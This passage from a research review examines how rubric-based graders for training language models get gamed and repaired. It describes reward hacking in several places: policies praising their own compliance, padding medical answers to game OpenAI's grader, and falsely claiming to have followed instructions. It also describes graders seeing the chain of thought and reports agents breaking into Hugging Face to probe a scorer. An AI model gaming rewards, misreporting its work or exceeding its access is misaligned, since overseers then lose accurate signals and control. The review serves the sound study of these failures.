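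| The same, plus comparisons with the starting model | 67.6% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| The same, plus comparisons with the previous step | 68.2% | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

Comparing answers to find new criteria worked better than examining them one at a time. However, much of the apparent gain on AlpacaEval comes from answer length. The human-written rubric raised the policy's win rate by 16.4 points, but this gain disappeared after adjusting for length. The criteria from comparisons added about another 8 points before the adjustment and 2.4 to 3.5 after it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, they added at most 1.9 points, or about four questions out of 198.

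Gemini preferred the trained policies, whereas in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, which began from the same model, judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Rezaei and colleagues' training differed in using human-written rubrics and far fewer prompts. They also told Gemini to count depth and detail in an answer's favour, which may have helped the trained policies.

The paper doesn't track how often the policies gamed their reward, so the gains may come from fuller rubrics in general rather than from catching tricks. Many of the new criteria also reward adding content. For a question about making a chemical compound, the new criteria included purification steps, scale-up advice and an economic analysis, along with one asking for concision. Another list printed for the same question is about nerve cells, which is clearly a mistake, though the researchers may have made it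 only when preparing the example.

### Evolving rubrics for research agents

Criteria that a language model writes from memory can be vague or out of date. This matters most for research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent using rubrics based on search results.

Before training, GPT-4.1 reads web search results and writes initial criteria for each question, which stay in place throughout. At each training step, the model reads the agent's reports and search records, then adds criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric doesn't yet cover. A fault might be copying passages word for word to earn a better citation score. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which scores varied most.

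Searching made the criteria more specific. More than half of them stated what a report should say, such as "mention benchmarks A and B", compared with 22% of the criteria a model wrote without searching. The rest were vaguer, such as "discuss benchmarks". Specific criteria are less ambiguous, and the judge needs less knowledge of its own to apply them.

To test the effect of evolving the criteria, the researchers trained another agent on the initial criteria alone. Its average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than the first agent's, and the difference grew during training. Reinforcement learning raised the first agent's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving criteria probably account for only a small part of the improvement.

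The most direct evidence about unwanted behaviour comes from a toy experiment. The researchers trained a model repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper, starting with one criterion, which was that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 added criteria against the code, which then appeared less often than under the fixed criterion. Because the experiment used only one question and such a thin rubric, it can show that the method is able to catch a fault, but not how often it would do so in ordinary training.

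Deleting criteria on which all answers score the same may have a drawback. Once every answer avoids code, the system removes the criterion against code because it no longer separates the answers. If the code returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores resembles POW3R's approach. The paper doesn't compare this rule with other ways of choosing criteria.

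Evolving rubrics didn't make the training reward a reliable guide to quality. The runs with the highest training reward didn't always produce the best models on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training and benchmark rubrics differ, and that policies may also have learned the training judge's particular preferences.

### Criteria against known tricks

If developers already know the trick, they can write a criterion against it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Meta while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved credit. The judge erred, but the rubric was also underspecified because it didn't rule out self-praise.

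The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other required that the last sentence not be cut off. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so it could not make up for self-praise by meeting the other criteria.

He and colleagues write that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't report how often gaming occurred with and without the criteria. They show one pair of answers to a teacher's request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes. The policy trained without them explained after each joke how it met the instructions, revised one of the jokes, and then repeated the whole set several times.

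They also trained the judge on human verdicts to reduce its errors. Its agreement with human labels on new examples rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. The researchers report that the policy exploited the original judge more than the trained one, and they again give a single example. Asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation points, the policy trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points, and kept producing revised versions until the answer broke off.

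The complete system, which used an all-or-nothing reward, raised the share of answers meeting every criterion on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it to only 53.6%. This measure favours the all-or-nothing reward because it gives no credit for meeting only some criteria. In the long-conversation category, the fractional reward did better (64.4% against 56.4%).

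Fixed criteria may not help against faults that vary from prompt to prompt. In Rezaei and colleagues' comparison, adding the same general criteria to every rubric lowered the win rate on general prompts from 62.2% to 59.1%, although it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score. Unlike these general criteria, Meta's were written for a trick that its researchers had already seen in their own runs.

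### When the rubric and policy change together

More recent systems train the rubric writer as well as the policy. Shan and Shao's survey describes three of these systems, Xu and colleagues' Rubric-ARM, EvoLM and RLCER. EvoLM pairs better and worse answers from the policy's output, and favours rubrics that lead a fixed judge to score the better answer much higher. RLCER applies its criteria to the steps of a model's reasoning. The survey doesn't compare how well these systems resist gaming.

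One objection to the whole approach is that the rubric and the policy can drift together, because each is updated using the other's output. Suppose a policy writes only cheerful letters that leave out the nodule. A system that compares these letters will find differences in warmth and layout but none in honesty, because they all omit the same fact. The new criteria could then reward ever warmer letters, and the score would keep rising while the policy moved further from what the doctor wanted.

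Comparing new answers with those of the starting model should offer some protection, since some of the older letters would mention the nodule. Rezaei and colleagues tried comparing with the starting model and with the previous step, and neither was clearly better. Comparing with the previous step gave slightly higher scores on most tests, but comparing with the starting model gave a higher win rate on expert prompts (61.0% against 56.5%). Both versions kept the human-written criteria throughout, which limits how far the standard can drift, as Shao and colleagues' permanent initial criteria do. The results therefore provide little evidence about systems without criteria that stay fixed.

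### Costs and human checks

Dropout is the cheapest of these remedies because the judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, and the system ignores some of the verdicts. A developer who pays for a separate call per criterion could save money by skipping the calls for dropped criteria. The reference judge in that study cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so using it for every reward would have been far more expensive.

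| Remedy | Gap it targets | Extra cost | Who or what checked the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Judge error, vague criteria | None, or one grouping of criteria before training for block dropout | A stronger model, using the benchmarks' rubrics |
| Criteria from comparisons | Underspecification | For each prompt at each step, eight comparisons and a merging call, plus answers from the earlier model | Language models and two tests with answer keys |
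| Evolving rubrics | Underspecification, some ambiguity | A web search for most prompts, then a call at each step that reads all the answers | Mainly language models, using rubrics that people wrote or checked |
| Criteria against known tricks | Underspecification, judge error | Two more criteria per rubric | Language models and a set of scripted checks, but only selected examples for the gaming itself |
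| Judge trained on human verdicts | Judge error | Human verdicts for about 19,000 prompts | The same benchmarks, with one example comparing the two judges |

The models that write and apply the criteria may not need to be expensive. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the same model they had built the agent from. After 1,000 steps, the agent's average had risen 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

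None of these trials had people compare answers from policies trained with the remedy to answers from policies trained without it. People did write many of the rubrics. But He and colleagues used human verdicts only to train and test their judge, and Rezaei and colleagues used them only to choose their judge.

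## What developers report from their own training

Most of the training runs described so far used small models and were done for research papers. Companies that train models for release have also described their judges and rubrics, and sometimes how a model gamed them. These accounts come from realistic conditions, but the developer chooses which cases to publish, and other researchers can rarely repeat them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that found unexpected solutions, some of which exploited loopholes in a reward. Sixteen were newly documented, and the researchers write that such stories mostly circulate informally. Published cases can therefore show that a kind of gaming happens, but not how often.

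### A model that judges its own answers

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it had trained Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters. For mathematics and programming, the reward came from answer keys and tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 graded itself. In one role, the actor, it wrote several answers to a prompt. In another, the critic, it compared the answers in pairs and ranked them using a combination of rubrics:

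- **Core rubrics** describe general qualities. An answer should be clear and relevant, keep the conversation natural, and stay objective, without flattering the user or commenting on the question itself.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open with praise for the user or the question, and must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request.
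- **Human-written rubrics** cover particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot's ban on self-justification targets the same kind of reward hacking that He and colleagues found at Meta. Moonshot also added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

The critic can weigh the rubrics against its own judgment, although Moonshot can make some of them mandatory. The rubrics therefore determine only part of the reward, as with the overall ratings that Gunjal and colleagues tested, and knowing all of them isn't enough to predict the ranking.

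When a model grades its own answers, the critic may share the actor's flaws. Moonshot therefore kept training the critic during reinforcement learning, using the actor's answers to tasks with checkable results. The company says this also improves the critic's grading on tasks whose results can't be checked.

That is plausible for some criteria. A critic that gets better at finding a false step in a proof may also get better at finding a false claim in a patient's letter. But no answer key determines whether "reassuring" means a calm tone or good news, so training on checkable tasks can't correct the critic if it misreads the word. Moonshot's account of the method doesn't compare the critic with one that stayed fixed.

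Moonshot also set a maximum length for each type of task, and cut off and penalised answers that exceeded it. This would have restrained the growth in length that Mahmoud and colleagues saw in their medical runs.

In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard, and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. The voters had no connection to the critic, so the votes are independent evidence that people liked the finished model. The votes can't show how much the rubrics contributed, because they reflect all of Moonshot's training.

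### Confident answers to ambiguous questions

Moonshot warns that its rubrics "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the prescriptive rules, which discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and to the clarity rubric, which rewards a single definite answer when the user asks for a recommendation. As a result, the model may occasionally sound more certain than it should. Moonshot describes this as a potential side effect and doesn't report how often it occurs.

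The first reason doesn't quite match the published rules, which forbid opening praise and self-justification but don't mention hedging. The critic may have used fuller versions of the rules, or it may have applied the ban on self-justification to expressions of doubt. The second would be a judge error, since the rule as written allows doubt.

In the letter about the lung scan, the sentence "this scan can't rule out cancer" sounds like a hedge, but the patient needs it. A critic that marks down hedging to stop one form of gaming could give a higher score to a letter that promises the spot is not cancer, which is a worse fault.

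### From chat to agents

Moonshot extended this approach in its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes judges for chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce items such as documents. The judges score qualities including helpfulness, relevance, appropriate level of detail, appearance of the item and strict instruction following. Their scores supplement rewards from checkable results, so a coding agent can be rewarded both for working code and for serving the user well.

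To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot uses "multiple alternative" rubrics "tailored to different task contexts". This could mean that several rubrics apply to the same answer, or that each type of task has its own. If several rubrics score one answer, a trick that satisfies only one of them gets less reward, much as in Shan and Shao's proposal to average over plausible rubrics. If each task has a single rubric, the policy can still learn a separate trick for each task. The description of the judges doesn't include the rubrics or compare how much gaming occurs with one rubric and with several.

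The report gives more detail on controlling length. Moonshot found that models trained under a rigid length limit often failed to make use of extra reasoning when they later had room for it. Its remedy, Toggle, switches the limit on and off during training:

- In the limited phase, an answer that exceeds the budget for its problem earns nothing, but only if the model's average score on that problem is already above a threshold.
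- In the other phase, the model can write up to the general maximum.

The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers, calculated once at the start. In tests on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle shortened output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance. Setting the budget this way requires knowing which answers are correct, and a letter to a patient has no correct answer. A developer could instead base the budget on the lengths of letters that doctors approve, but Moonshot doesn't report testing this.

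### A judge that never saw the instruction

OpenAI's tutorial *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the most complete account of a gamed rubric. It shows customers how to train the o4-mini model on 100 medical questions with short known answers. The prompt included an instruction to reply with "exactly one phrase". The training judge, GPT-4.1, received the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the prompt.

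The judge added up points for several kinds of similarity:

| Relation to the reference answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some shared words | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

Scores soon rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, because the model padded its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model prescribed chewable aspirin with a dose and added nitroglycerin. OpenAI says clinical accuracy did not improve.

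Padding raised scores because of how the rubric assigned credit. Suppose the model is equally unsure whether the answer is aspirin or nitroglycerin, and the judge treats the two as one family. Naming only the right drug scores 1.00 and naming only the wrong one scores 0.35, an average of 0.675. Naming both could score 0.85 every time if the judge credits everything except an exact match. Under these scoring assumptions, the model does better on average by naming both unless it is more than about 77% sure of one drug.

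The rubric was underspecified. The policy was given an explicit rule against padding, but the judge's rubric included no criterion for it, and training rewarded the policy for breaking the rule. In most of the rubric training described earlier, only the judge was given the standard.

OpenAI rewrote the rubric with help from another model, o3, using examples of the padded answers. The new version sorts each answer into one of six levels of clinical similarity, from the same concept down to unrelated, and calculates

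score = 0.90 × clinical similarity + 0.10 × text similarity − 0.05 if an important word such as "acute" is missing.

An unrelated answer scores 0. Extra words lower the text similarity, but that term adds at most 0.10 to the score, so the defence against padding depends mainly on the level the judge chooses. In the aspirin example, naming both drugs would score about 0.79 if the judge treated the second drug as a harmless addition (level 2), and about 0.43 if it called the answer a wrong variant (level 3). A single guess would average about 0.65, assuming that the wrong drug falls into level 4, so naming both drugs would still score higher than guessing if the judge chose level 2.

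The new rubric also includes a worked example that contradicts the rubric's formula. The example gives "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 against the reference "acute pancreatitis", but the formula should subtract 0.05 for the missing "acute", which gives 0.793. A judge that follows the example will score such answers differently from one that follows the formula.

OpenAI says training with the repaired judge led the model to give more appropriate and concise answers. On 100 test questions, the trained model averaged 0.719 over three runs, compared with 0.667 for the original o4-mini. But the same judge supplied both the training reward and these scores, and OpenAI checked it with o3 instead of medical experts. The tutorial tells customers to have experts check the judge for any real product.

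### Advice to customers

OpenAI's *Graders* documentation recommends comparing the grader's scores with evaluations by human experts to detect "grader hacking", its term for a model gaming the grader.

Before training, customers should collect answers of known quality and check that the grader ranks them correctly. They should add difficult cases as they find them, and show the grader examples of great, fair and poor answers. The padded answers in the tutorial appeared only after training began, so customers would need to repeat the check on new answers during training.

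OpenAI also advises using a score that rises gradually instead of a pass-or-fail grade, because it shows the training algorithm which changes helped. But in the tutorial, a gradual score that gave partial credit for related terms also rewarded padding.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says the method "works best with unambiguous tasks". It suggests giving several experts only the instructions and information that the model will have. If careful experts working independently reach different answers, the task may need rewording. This test takes little effort, and a developer could apply it to the letter task by asking five doctors to write the letter. It can find ambiguous instructions but not gaps in the grader. In the tutorial, the model gamed the rubric even though doctors would probably agree that the answer to the question was aspirin.

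The same guide warns that high scores may reflect reward hacking and tells customers to inspect the model's answers before using it. Yet the service automatically keeps the three saved versions with the highest average reward, as calculated by the customer's own grader on a separate set of prompts. Testing on new prompts can show that a model has memorised its training questions, but not that it has learned a trick that works on every prompt, so the version that uses such a trick most may be among the three kept. A customer who wants an earlier version has to pause the training to save one.

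### Graders and the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can search it for signs of gaming, such as o3's remark about cheating at the Tower of Hanoi. If a judge scores the reasoning as well as the answer, training may teach the model to omit such remarks and keep cheating.

OpenAI stated in a September 2026 document on safety cases for its training that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. However, it has also disclosed that graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI's evidence made it less concerned about these particular incidents, but it expects that enough training of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. It still aims to keep graders away from the reasoning and is working on better internal processes.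 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis after discussions with OpenAI staff.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

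### What outsiders can't check

Developers disclose different parts of their rewards, and no account covers all of them. Moonshot published Kimi K2's core and prescriptive rubrics but not the ones its staff wrote for particular instructions. OpenAI published both of the tutorial's rubrics in full, but they were for a small demonstration rather than a released model. OpenAI's earlier accounts of its own models, which describe GPT-4's refusal grader and rule-based rewards, explain the method but cover only safety.

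The judges are harder to examine than the rubrics. Kimi K2's critic changed throughout training, so nobody can tell from the finished model how an earlier version would have scored a particular answer. Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate how much credit was wrong because they had the judge, the rubric and the policy's answers at every stage. Outsiders don't have these records for a commercial model.

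Failed runs are the least visible in developers' reports. If a company tries ten rubrics, finds that the policy games nine of them and publishes only the tenth, its report will look the same as one from a company whose first rubric worked. The OpenAI tutorial is unusual because it includes the failed rubric and its training curve.

*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes an outside researcher's trial of OpenAI's service for training its models with reinforcement learning. The researcher used model graders, among other kinds, and trained a model to write jokes. The researcher found that a model trained through the service couldn't grade another run, which rules out a set-up like Kimi K2's, where the judge learns alongside the policy. OpenAI has since closed the service to new users and is winding it down. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the same kind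 of training for o4-mini, and for GPT-5 by invitation only.
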